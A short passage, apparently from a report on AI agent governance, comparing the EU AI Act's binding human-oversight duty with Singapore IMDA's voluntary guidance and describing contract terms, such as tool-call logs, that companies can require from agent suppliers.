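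Unlike this guidance, the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight will be legally binding for high-risk systems once it applies. The duty depends mainly on what a system is for, so it can cover an agent, though the shop's refund agent probably falls outside it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana's claim that the Act does not consider agents because it predates their widespread use is therefore too broad.

Voluntary guidance can become binding through a contract. IMDA recommends that companies using another firm's agent consider contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and ask for features such as logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these features, IMDA suggests choosing another product or restricting what the agent can access.
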